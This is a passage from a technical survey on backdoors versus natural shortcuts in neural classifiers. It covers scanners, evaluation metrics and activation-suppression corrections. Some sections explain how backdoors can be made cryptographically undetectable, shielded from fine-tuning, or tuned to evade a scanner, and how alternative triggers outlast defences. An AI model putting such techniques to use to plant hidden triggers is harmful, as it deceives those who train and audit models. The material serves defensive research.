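The test removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms, but it also cleared up to 30% of the poisoned models that the scanner had caught. In one of these models, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in whether the sign had a red or a white border, so the trigger shared its main feature with the class difference. The test made the opposite error, failing to remove a false alarm, when two classes were nearly identical, because almost any small disturbance then changed the prediction, including ones that resembled neither class.

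The test doesn't depend on false labels. Liu and colleagues also tried it on 17 clean ImageNet networks and six with a clean-label backdoor. It kept five of the six backdoored networks flagged and reduced false alarms from 16 to 3.

These results are compatible with the claim that triggers and features are indistinguishable without assumptions, because EX-RAY assumes that the defender has clean images that show what the classes look like. If some of the clean images of benign lesions include coloured patches, the patch is part of the difference between the classes and should count as natural. If none of them do, the patch is as foreign to the class as a planted square, and EX-RAY would probably classify it as planted. EX-RAY separates features that are typical of the target class in a trusted sample from features that are not. For many natural shortcuts, this is different from testing whether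 someone planted them.

Whether a trigger is planted or natural may still matter for correction. Liu and colleagues took five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, added the triggers found by the scanner to images of the victim class, and fine-tuned the networks to break the link with the target class. They then measured how large a trigger had to be to work again. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers and from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones, while accuracy fell by 1.0 and 2.8 points respectively. Planted triggers were thus easier to remove, with less loss of accuracy, probably because the network doesn't need their features for anything else. Liu and colleagues call this an initial insight; they tested only ten networks and measured success indirectly. Before the repair, the planted triggers were smaller on average than the natural ones, the reverse of Tao and colleagues'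 example.

Later work has had more success in correcting natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the kinds they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two points. In Chen and colleagues' vulnerability detectors, a similar procedure lowered the average attack success rate of natural triggers to 3.0% and left accuracy about the same. However, this procedure protects only against triggers that the search has found.

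### Backdoors that need a key

A planted backdoor can also differ from a natural weakness in who can use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm could plant a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application after a slight change, then sell the changes to applicants.

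Their construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The firm adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier's normal output if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier is as accurate as before. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even after seeing inputs that other people have altered. A scanner therefore could not find this trigger by optimisation in any practical amount of time. By contrast, anyone can find natural weaknesses by searching for them.

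Someone who examines the network's weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for simple networks with a random first layer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even full inspection of the network cannot detect this backdoor. The firm runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. But the trigger is a fixed pattern added to the input, so anyone who has seen one altered input can copy it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both impossible to copy and impossible to detect by inspection.

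"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any neural network can be rebuilt at a similar size so that it computes the same function but gradient descent does not change it. A dishonest trainer could use this to protect a backdoor from fine-tuning, while a natural shortcut would have no such deliberate protection.

All of this requires control over training, which an attacker who only contributes poisoned images doesn't have. Anyone who has seen a visible trigger, such as a green box or yellow square, can use it. Secrecy therefore distinguishes some planted backdoors from natural weaknesses, but it doesn't distinguish the visible triggers that experimenters typically use to test corrections.

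### One problem or two

Some researchers treat triggers and shortcuts as one problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a trigger as an adversarial feature that someone adds to the inputs and that correlates with the target class only because of how the dataset was created. On this view, a planted trigger and a photographer's tag both result from distorted sampling, which is intentional for the trigger and accidental for the tag. Intentional cues can also be benign, like the watermarks developers use to prove they own a model.

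*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar grouping by studying distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. It uses the term "environmental change" for cases where an input's content predicts the label equally well in every setting, but the relation between the label and another feature, such as the background of a bird picture, varies between settings. The paper discusses backdoor attacks under this heading, and its formal definition covers both attacks with false labels and attacks with correct ones. The grouping suits attacks with correct labels, because their data look like those of a simulated shortcut.

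Attacks with false labels resemble natural shortcuts less closely, because flipped labels make content a worse predictor of the label in training than in use. The flips affect only 2% of the stop signs in the traffic-sign example, but a third of class 0 in Bareeva and colleagues' experiment. A method designed for shortcuts relies on content to predict the label, and for that third the prediction would not match the label.

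Defences against planted backdoors may not work on natural ones, even where the definitions agree. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* suggests that backdoor defences could also help with shortcuts, but the results on natural backdoors are discouraging. In Tao and colleagues' 56 models, existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones. Chen and colleagues tried four defences that filter the training data, change the training or clean up the inputs, and none worked consistently. One raised the attack success rate of the natural triggers in CodeBERT from 37.7% to 47.1%.

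### What separates the conditions if appearance does not

How poisoned images are labelled can affect how well a defence works. Khaddaj and colleagues compared their detector with Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence that assumes poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones. This assumption is plausible when the labels are false. In the six experiments with false labels or deliberately obscured content, recovery accuracy with this defence was 85% to 86%, slightly better than with their own detector. In the other two, the trigger was on correctly labelled and otherwise unaltered images, as in a partial shortcut. Recovery accuracy there fell to 82% and 71%, compared with 84% and 85% for their own detector, which makes no assumption about labels.

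Whether someone can control the cue at test time depends on where the model is used, and the same cue can appear by accident in one setting and be used in an attack in another. Nauta and colleagues' insertion test with coloured patches shows how someone with access to the images could exploit a natural shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that renaming a variable from "id" to "jupyter_eid" made StarCoder, a code model, describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. An attacker could use that name deliberately, but a programmer might also choose it by chance. How often a cue does harm therefore depends on how often it occurs by chance or how often someone adds it deliberately.

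An attacker can also adapt to a correction. To test EX-RAY against this, Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a poisoned network with an extra penalty that made its activations on triggered images resemble those on real images of the target class. EX-RAY still detected the poisoned network, but its false alarms on 20 clean networks rose from none to 65% as the penalty increased. The penalty also lowered the poisoned network's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%. A milder penalty lowered accuracy by only one or two points and still produced false alarms on 20% of the clean networks. A test on fixed data can be fair for a natural shortcut, which does not change in response to a correction, but for a planted trigger it only covers attackers who did not know which correction to expect.

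## What each measure shows under each condition

Accuracy on images that contain the cue starts out low under a backdoor and high under a shortcut, because a trigger is associated with the wrong class and a shortcut with the right one. In the bird experiments of Bareeva and colleagues, an uncorrected network correctly classified 12.1% of the images with the backdoor trigger and 100% of those with a simulated shortcut. A rise in this accuracy is a sign of repair in the backdoored network, but a high score in the shortcut network is not evidence of repair, because the network would score just as high without any correction.

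The two readings differ because the test images come from different classes. Triggered test images show classes other than the target, while images that naturally contain a shortcut mostly show the class it accompanies. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, obtained both readings from one standard network. Many ImageNet training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but the validation images of cartons have none. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images raised the network's accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points and lowered its accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 76.1% to 49.4%.

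Here, t is the class the cue points to, whether an attacker chose that class or a shortcut happened to occur with it. The table gives the usual readings before any correction.

| Measure | Backdoored model | Model with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | high | lower, mainly in class t |
| Attack success rate | near 100% | anything from low to high |
| Recovery accuracy | near zero | anything from low to high |
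| Accuracy gap (with cue minus without) | strongly negative outside class t | positive in class t |
| Worst-group accuracy | low, in a group with the trigger | low, in a group where cue and class disagree |

### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y ), for images x without the cue.

For a backdoored model, accuracy on images without the trigger measures only how much the correction has harmed normal performance. For a model with a shortcut, accuracy on images without the shortcut also reflects how much the model relies on it. Li and colleagues' network correctly classified only 48% of the carton images without a watermark, and a good correction should raise that figure. If the test images come from the same archive as the training data, those that contain the shortcut have to be separated out first, because they would inflate the figure.

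Some defences clean each input before it reaches the model. *BDFirewall* (2025) also applies its cleaning step to the clean test images, so its clean accuracy includes any damage from that step. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide the loss of clean accuracy by the clean accuracy before correction. A fall from 90% to 81% and a fall from 60% to 54% therefore both count as a 10% loss.

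Many papers do not report clean accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences. Papers reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%, respectively. In their own experiments on ImageNet, every defence they tested except Metasift either left the attack success rate high or reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing. Metasift failed against the *Narcissus* trigger on the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, where it suppressed the attack only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits.

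### Attack success rate and recovery accuracy

Recovery accuracy follows the formula for the ASR, with the true class y in place of the target class t:

Recovery accuracy = P( f(x + c) = y | y ≠ t )

Suppose a corrected model assigns 50 of 1,000 triggered images to the target class, 550 to their true class and 400 to other classes. The attack success rate is 5% and the recovery accuracy is 55%. To find out why the 400 were misclassified, one has to test the same images without the trigger. If the model gets 900 right, the trigger still lowers its accuracy by 35 percentage points, although the model rarely assigns triggered images to the target class. If the model gets only 550 right, the trigger may no longer have any effect, and the correction has damaged the model.

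Dunnett and colleagues also normalise recovery accuracy, by subtracting it from the clean accuracy before correction and dividing the result by that same clean accuracy. If the clean accuracy before correction is 92%, this gives (92 − 55)/92 = 0.40 in both cases. Their ratio for clean accuracy separates them, at 0.02 and 0.40. They compared 16 correction methods on eight attacks, in 122,236 experiments. SAU and FT-SAM, which both fine-tune the model, lowered the ASR most reliably but still did poorly on recovery.

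In a two-class task, recovery accuracy adds no information to ASR, because the model classifies a triggered image correctly whenever it does not assign it to the target class. A model that always predicts the non-target class has an ASR of 0% and a recovery accuracy of 100%. Only its clean accuracy, which is 50% if the classes are equally large, shows the problem.

Recovery accuracy can also be low even when the model ignores the trigger, because the trigger can hide useful parts of the image. In one of Bareeva and colleagues' example images, the green box covers much of the bird's beak. The accuracy of a network trained on unpoisoned data and tested on the same triggered images is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

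The floor of the ASR depends on the test set. Dunnett and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class, as the definition requires. If those images stay in, even a perfect classifier has an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10, because each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test images.

Both measures also work for shortcuts if someone inserts the cue into images of other classes, which makes the ASR a kind of insertion test.

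### The accuracy gap

Gap for class k = P( f(x) = k | y = k, cue present ) − P( f(x) = k | y = k, cue absent )

A shortcut produces a positive gap in class t, and a backdoor produces a negative gap in the other classes. Testing a backdoored model on class t alone would not reveal the backdoor, because the trigger pushes those images towards their correct label.

A gap near zero can mean that the model has been repaired or that its accuracy has collapsed. A model with 90% accuracy on both kinds of image has a gap of zero, and so does one with 20% on both. Li and colleagues' results on *UrbanCars*, a dataset they assembled from cut-out photographs, include such a case. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car stands in front of an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training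 data, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. Li and colleagues define the gap as the difference between accuracy on images mixed in the training proportions and accuracy on images where the cue does not match the car.

Two corrections left almost the same gap when neither background nor object matched. The gap was 6.3 points with SUBG, which discards training images until all groups are equally large, and 5.9 points with Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method. But SUBG had lowered accuracy in the training proportions from 97.6% to 71.1%, so its accuracy on the mismatched images was only 64.8%, compared with 90.8% for Last Layer Ensemble. Reports of a gap should therefore include at least one of the two accuracies used to calculate it.

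### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of P( f(x) = k | y = k, cue = a ) over all classes k and both values of a, "present" and "absent".

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines groups this way. For a backdoored model, the worst group is normally images from a class other than t with the trigger added. For a shortcut, it may be images from class t without the cue or images from another class with it. If the worst group is rare, an average over all images would hide either failure.

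Rare groups also make worst-group accuracy noisy. With 25 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 8 points, and the minimum over many groups tends to come from a group that scored low by chance. Dividing the groups more finely can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, built datasets with 400 groups each, from 20 classes in 20 visual styles. They proposed tuning methods on the M worst groups instead of the single worst, and found that this gave better final worst-group accuracy when there were many groups. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, tripled the size of one test set to measure worst-group accuracy more precisely. It also warns that groups can differ in noise and difficulty, so a low score may come from a hard group and not from reliance on a cue.

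A correction can raise worst-group accuracy by making the model predict the neglected class more readily. If a network starts classifying doubtful lesions as malignant, it will catch more malignant ones but also raise more false alarms. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest share of correct predictions among the images assigned to any one class.

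A method's worst-group accuracy may not carry over to new images of the same group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group in CelebA. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, a method that was slightly ahead on the original data, fell by about 34.7%.

### The insertion test

Insertion rate = P( f(x + c) ≠ f(x) | y ≠ t )

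Unlike the ASR, this measure compares each image with itself, so it does not count images that the model already assigned to class t without the cue. But it counts every other change of prediction, including those that occur because the cue covers something important. For example, Li and colleagues' watermark lowered the standard network's accuracy by 26.7 points but raised the average probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points, so much of the loss probably came from the watermark obscuring the picture. Counting only changes towards class t reduces this problem, and inserting an unfamiliar pattern of the same size gives an estimate of the obscuring effect that remains.

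The test can also miss reliance altogether, as in the linear example with the full shortcut. Recording the change in the score as well as the prediction would have detected it. For backdoors, this matters more after correction, when a weakened trigger may change the score by slightly too little to change the prediction. Before correction, the trigger nearly always changes the prediction.

### The share of attribution on the cue

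Attribution methods give each pixel i a relevance r_i for the prediction. The share that falls on the cue is

Attribution share = ( sum of |r_i| over the pixels of the cue ) / ( sum of |r_i| over all pixels ).

Bareeva and colleagues measure the share of relevance that falls on a region of the image, using a method that traces the output back through the layers. This requires no change to the image, but it does not measure whether the prediction is right. In one backdoored network, VGG16, a correction looked successful by this measure because it cut the share on the green box from 22.7% to 11.8%, but accuracy on triggered images fell from 27.3% to zero.

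The share of the heatmap that falls on the cue also depends on the cue's size, since a patch that covers a tenth of the image would get 10% of an even heatmap. Some triggers have no region to measure. Dunnett and colleagues' attacks include one that blends a faint picture into the whole image and one that slightly warps the whole image.

Heatmaps are more useful for finding natural shortcuts than for finding backdoors, because a heatmap can only highlight what is in the image, and ordinary images contain the shortcut but not the trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, asked five people to identify poisoned networks from heatmaps of clean images. They were right 52% of the time, which is about chance, though the sample was small.

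### Other patterns that activate a backdoor

All of these measures require someone to know the cue, and a model can pass every test of that cue and still have a related fault. Sun and colleagues found that poisoned networks also respond to patterns that the attacker never used. In a network with five ImageNet classes, the planted trigger had an ASR of 72.6%, while a different patch derived from the network itself reached 89.2%. Patches made in the same way hardly affected clean networks. In a user study, the participants' patches had an ASR of 97% on poisoned networks and 6% on clean ones, so the poisoning seems to have created the weakness.

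In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested whether such patterns still work after a correction. They planted four kinds of trigger in two types of network, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and tried three defences. Trigger-aware unlearning trains the model further on images that contain the trigger but are labelled correctly. NAD fine-tunes the model to match a clean model's internal attention maps. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons.

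Abad and colleagues report that alternative patterns still succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence has reduced the original trigger to chance. This holds mainly for trigger-aware unlearning. On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the ASR of the original triggers to between 9% and 21%, while alternative patterns reached 74% to 87%. After NAD, the original triggers had an ASR of 8% to 10% and the alternative patterns 63% to 85%. When the team unlearned the alternative patterns themselves, new patterns reached 95% to 99% on CIFAR-10 for three of the four kinds of trigger. Results were mixed for the fourth kind, which differs from image to image.

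The difficulty is to show that these patterns use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute a separate pattern for each image, as one does for an ordinary *adversarial example*, a small change that makes a network misclassify an image. Networks are generally vulnerable to adversarial examples even if nobody has poisoned them. To separate the two, the team defined a backdoor direction in a late layer,

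d = ( m_trigger − m_clean ) / ‖ m_trigger − m_clean ‖,

where m_trigger and m_clean are the average activations of the same images with and without the original trigger. When they moved the activations of clean images along d as far as the trigger would, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then searched for patterns that both produced the target class and moved the activations along d.

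This criterion doesn't separate the two very well. Ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the target class succeeded about as often as the team's patterns and were fairly well aligned with d, though less so. Abad and colleagues conclude that both methods reach the same backdoor region. But moving along d raises the target class's score, so almost any change that makes the network choose that class is likely to point partly along d, with or without a backdoor.

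A search on clean networks would help settle this, but the team tested those networks only with the original triggers, which had no effect. Sun and colleagues included clean networks, and their results favour the backdoor explanation, but they did not test corrected models. A low ASR for the known trigger therefore does not make a model hard to push into the target class. It is still unknown how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor.

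### Several shortcuts at once

A model may stop relying on the shortcut under test but rely more on another. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to measure this. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both did not match the car. Group DRO is a training method that gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss. Group DRO and SUBG both need labels for the cues they are meant to correct.

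| Method | Cue labels used | Accuracy in training proportions | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| SUBG | background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
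| SUBG | object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

With labels for only one cue, both methods reduced the model's dependence on that cue but increased its dependence on the other. When the background stops being useful, the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so it remains useful for classification. SUBG with object labels would look completely successful on a benchmark that tested only the object, but it lowered accuracy on cars with the wrong background from 82.3% to 32.9%.

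Worst-group accuracy can also fail to reflect the trade-off, because the worst group is usually the one where neither cue matches. With background labels, Group DRO reduced the accuracy loss on those images from 69.2 to 56.5 points, an apparent improvement, but the loss from a mismatched object more than doubled.

Methods that guess the cue labels had the same problem. One of them, EIIL, infers the labels from the predictions of a briefly trained network. After one pass through the data, such a network relies mostly on the background, and EIIL then reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but increased the object gap to 24.7. When Li and colleagues trained the first network for two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8. Last Layer Ensemble kept both single-cue gaps below 3 points by training on images in which the team had swapped both cues between classes,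 but it requires someone to know both cues in advance.

The evidence from ImageNet is more mixed. Li and colleagues tested three cues: object texture, background and a watermark, which they added to the validation images to make *ImageNet-W*. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy loss on a texture test from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. Altering backgrounds had the same effect on cartons. But the validation set has only 50 images per class, so 6 points is three carton images. Across all 1,000 classes, the accuracy loss from the watermark hardly changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9 with altered textures and 25.0 with altered backgrounds. UrbanCars gives much stronger support for the claim that correcting one shortcut can strengthen another, although its two cues are simulated and far more regular than most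 natural ones.

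## Suppressing an internal direction under both conditions

If a network represents a cue as a single direction in its activations, someone who knows that direction can filter it out while the network runs, without further training. Bareeva and colleagues tested two versions of this correction on a backdoor and on simulated shortcuts. In both conditions, the simpler version made some networks give the same answer for every picture, and some of their scores then looked as if the correction had worked.

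### Computing the direction

Computing a CAV requires two groups of images, one with the cue and one without. Running image i through the network up to a chosen layer gives a vector of activations aᵢ. The label tᵢ is +1 if the image contains the cue and −1 if it does not.

A *filter-based* CAV is the weight vector of a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations. With ridge regression, for example, the weights h and an offset b minimise

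Σ (tᵢ − hᵀaᵢ − b)² + λ‖h‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. A *pattern-based* CAV, which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Navigating Neural Space*, comes from the reverse regression, which predicts the activations from the label. It minimises

Σ ‖aᵢ − h tᵢ − b‖²,

and the solution is h = cov(a, t) / var(t). With only two labels, this vector points from the average activations without the cue to the average activations with it.

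The classifier's weights can differ a lot from the pattern-based CAV. Suppose one neuron responds to both the cue and the brightness of the image, and a second neuron responds only to brightness. The best way to detect the cue is to subtract the second neuron from the first, so the classifier's weights are (1, −1). But adding the cue to an image changes only the first neuron, so the activations shift by (1, 0). If images with and without the cue are equally bright on average, the pattern-based CAV is also (1, 0). Suppressing (1, −1) would disturb the second neuron, which does not respond to the cue.

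Pahde and colleagues checked this by adding cues to images and recording how the activations changed. They compared each CAV with that change using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In VGG16, a standard image network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true change in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The filter-based CAVs separated the two groups of images better, so the best direction for removing a cue is not the best one for detecting it.

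Bareeva and colleagues found the same for the green box in their bird pictures. When they computed the CAVs in ResNet18 from pairs of pictures that differed only in the box, the pattern-based CAV had a similarity of 0.82 with the true change, and the filter-based CAV had one of 0.10. With ordinary training pictures instead, the similarities fell to 0.56 and 0.04.

Pairs mattered even more for some natural cues. In an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ISIC2019, a later version of the skin-lesion archive, the pattern-based CAV for the coloured patches had a similarity of −0.08 when it was computed from archive images, so it was useless as a direction to suppress. When the team made pairs by cutting patches out of some images and pasting them onto others, the similarity rose to 0.45. Experimenters who insert a cue can always make such pairs, so results with simulated cues may be better than someone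 correcting a natural shortcut could expect.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) advises taking both groups of images from the same class, because the CAV will otherwise mix the cue with whatever distinguishes the classes. This advice is ambiguous for a backdoor, where the relabelled images' true class differs from their label. Comparing the relabelled birds with others labelled "class 1" would mix the green box with the difference between the species, so both groups must share a true class. Bareeva and colleagues used class 0 birds for both.

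If only a few images with the cue are known, a rough CAV can help find more. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, rank all images by their activation along the CAV, have a person check the highest-ranked ones, and recompute the CAV from the corrected labels. This method suits natural shortcuts, which occur in ordinary images. For a backdoor, it works only if the defender still has some of the poisoned data.

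### Removing the cue from every image

*P-ClArC* (Projective Class Artifact Compensation), the method of Anders and colleagues, replaces the activations a at one layer with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z⁻).

- a is the activation vector of the current image.
- z⁻ is the average activation vector of images without the cue.
- v is the CAV, scaled to length 1.
- vᵀ(a − z⁻) is a single number, the distance along v between the current image and the average clean image. Multiplying it by v turns it back into a vector, which the method subtracts.

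Afterwards, every image has the same value along v as the average clean image. Nothing changes at right angles to v.

The method assumes that adding the cue to an image moves its activations along v. It also assumes that the network encodes everything else at right angles to v, so that clean images all have about the same value along v and the correction leaves their activations unchanged.

A small example shows what happens if the second assumption fails. A layer has two activations, and the network predicts class 1 if the first is positive and class 0 if it is negative. Clean birds of class 0 lie at (−1, 0) and clean birds of class 1 at (1, 0). A trigger adds (2, 2), so a class 0 bird with the trigger lies at (1, 2) and the network assigns it to class 1. The pattern-based CAV computed from class 0 birds points along (1, 1), and z⁻ is (−1, 0). P-ClArC correctly returns the bird with the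 trigger to (−1, 0). But it also moves a clean class 1 bird from (1, 0) to (0, −1), on the boundary between the classes, because the trigger's direction has a component along the difference between clean birds of the two classes.

The reference point z⁻ also matters, and the best choice depends on the condition. In the linear traffic-sign models, P-ClArC amounts to replacing the cue t with a fixed value. Using the clean value, t = 0, has the same effect as setting w_t to zero, which repaired the backdoored model but left the full-shortcut model's boundary off centre. Using t = 0.5 correctly moves the shortcut model's boundary to zero but puts every stop sign on the backdoored model's boundary. Anders and colleagues use the average of the clean images to keep clean images unchanged. They also suggest averaging over all images of the affected class, with and without the cue, which moves the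 boundary.

In tests by Anders and colleagues, P-ClArC did little harm to a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. They used it to suppress cues such as the mannequin heads that often appear in pictures of stoles. On unaltered images, the average scores for the correct class and for the class with the cue changed by at most 0.03, on a scale where each image's largest score is 1. When they added the mannequin-head CAV to the activations of other images in a middle layer, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.87. They acknowledge that removing a vector they had just added is an easy test, so they also used heatmaps to check that the CAV represented the right part of the image. The best layer depended on the cue. Simple cues such as a laptop lid were clearest in early layers, while mannequin heads were clearest in later ones.

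For several cues at once, the CAVs become the columns of a matrix V, and the formula becomes

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z⁻).

This removes every combination of the CAVs, which can be more than intended. Bareeva and colleagues give a three-dimensional example in which clean images of one class centre on (0, 8, 0). Images of the same class centre on (1, 8, 8) when they contain one cue and on (1, 1, 8) when they contain another. The other class centres on (6, 1, 1). The two cue directions, (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8), differ only in the second coordinate, so suppressing both also fixes that coordinate for every image. Because the second coordinate helps to distinguish the classes, many images of the other class are then misclassified.

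### Removing it only when necessary

*R-ClArC* (Reactive Class Artifact Compensation) is Bareeva and colleagues' attempt to limit this damage. It applies the same projection, but only to images that meet a condition:

- With the *class condition*, the network must have predicted a class associated with the cue. For example, if a network has learned to recognise horses by the striped hurdles they jump over, suppressing stripes makes sense when it predicts "horse" but not when it predicts "zebra".
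- With the *cue condition*, a separate linear classifier must have detected the cue in the activations.
- The combined version requires both.

All other images pass through unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the cue condition leaves a clean class 1 bird at (1, 0), but a class 1 bird with the trigger still moves from (3, 2) to (0, −1), which is on the boundary.

### The bird experiments

The pictures come from software that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) developed for *FunnyBirds*, a synthetic dataset for evaluating explanation methods. Each species is a combination of a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and each picture also has random background objects, lighting and camera position. Experimenters can add or remove a single object and know exactly which pixels it covers.

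Bareeva and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures of each species for the backdoor, in which relabelled class 0 birds carry the green box. For the shortcut, they generated 1,000 pictures of each of ten species and kept all labels correct. Half of the class 0 pictures contained one to ten objects from a special set of ten that appeared in no other class. Every picture had at least ten background objects, so the number of objects did not indicate the class. Classes 0 to 3 differed only in the beak, which encouraged the network to use the special objects.

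The team applied the corrections after the last convolutional layer, using pattern-based CAVs computed from pairs. The class condition was met when the network predicted class 1 for the backdoor and class 0 for the shortcut. The table gives accuracy and F1 in percent. F1 is an average over the classes, and a class the network never predicts contributes zero.

| Network | Correction | Backdoor: clean accuracy | Backdoor: clean F1 | Backdoor: accuracy with box | Shortcut: clean accuracy | Shortcut: clean F1 | Shortcut: accuracy with objects |
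|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | none | 98.8 | 98.7 | 12.1 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| | P-ClArC | 40.1 | 28.6 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 40.1 | 28.6 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| | R-ClArC, cue | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 97.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| VGG16 | none | 98.8 | 98.7 | 27.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.0 |
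| | P-ClArC | 59.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 98.8 | 98.7 | 27.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.0 |
| | R-ClArC, cue | 95.2 | 94.9 | 3.0 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 98.8 | 98.7 | 27.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 99.4 | 99.4 | 6.1 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 97.0 |
| | P-ClArC | 91.6 | 90.9 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| | R-ClArC, class | 99.4 | 99.4 | 6.1 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
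| | R-ClArC, cue | 99.4 | 99.4 | 3.0 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 1.5 |
| | R-ClArC, both | 99.4 | 99.4 | 6.1 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 1.5 |

Bareeva and colleagues conclude that P-ClArC does serious collateral damage and that R-ClArC mostly avoids it. The table supports this, but it also allows a stronger inference that they do not draw.

In the backdoored ResNet18, P-ClArC raised accuracy on birds with the box from 12.1% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 40.1%. The percentages fit a test set of 67 clean birds from class 0, 100 clean birds from class 1, and 33 birds from class 0 with the box. A network that always predicted class 0 would correctly classify all 33 birds with the box and 67 of the 167 clean birds, or 40.1%. Its F1 would be 57.3% for class 0 and zero for class 1, an average of 28.6%. These figures match the reported ones exactly, so the 100% accuracy on birds with the box does not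 reflect a repair.

The same arithmetic fits most of the other P-ClArC rows. The backdoored VGG16 has the scores of a network that always predicts class 1. In the shortcut condition, ResNet18 has the scores of a network that always predicts class 0, and VGG16 comes close to this. EfficientNet-B0 has the scores of a network that always predicts the same species from classes 1 to 9. Only the backdoored EfficientNet-B0 could still distinguish the species after P-ClArC, but the trigger still worked on it. It correctly classified one bird with the box, compared with two before the correction.

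These constant answers explain much of what R-ClArC did. With the class condition, the backdoored VGG16 applied the projection only to birds it had already assigned to class 1, and the projection assigned them to class 1 again. No prediction changed, so accuracy and F1 scores stayed the same. Yet the share of relevance on the green box fell by half, about as much as with P-ClArC. R-ClArC also changed no predictions in the ResNet18 and VGG16 with the shortcut, where the projection returned class 0 for birds already assigned to class 0. In the EfficientNet-B0 with the shortcut, the projection reassigned all those birds to another species, and accuracy on class 0 birds with the objects fell from 97.0% to zero.

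The one apparent success against the backdoor is ResNet18 with the cue condition or the combined version. Accuracy on birds with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. But the network still predicts class 0 for every test bird the projection is applied to, so the correction amounts to detecting the green box and changing the prediction to class 0. This is right for all the test birds with the box because they all belong to class 0. The test set has no class 1 birds next to a green box. The corrected network would probably assign those to class 0 too, although the uncorrected network would very likely have classified them correctly. With ten species, always changing the prediction to the same class could restore only one of them.

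### Why the trigger overlaps with the target class

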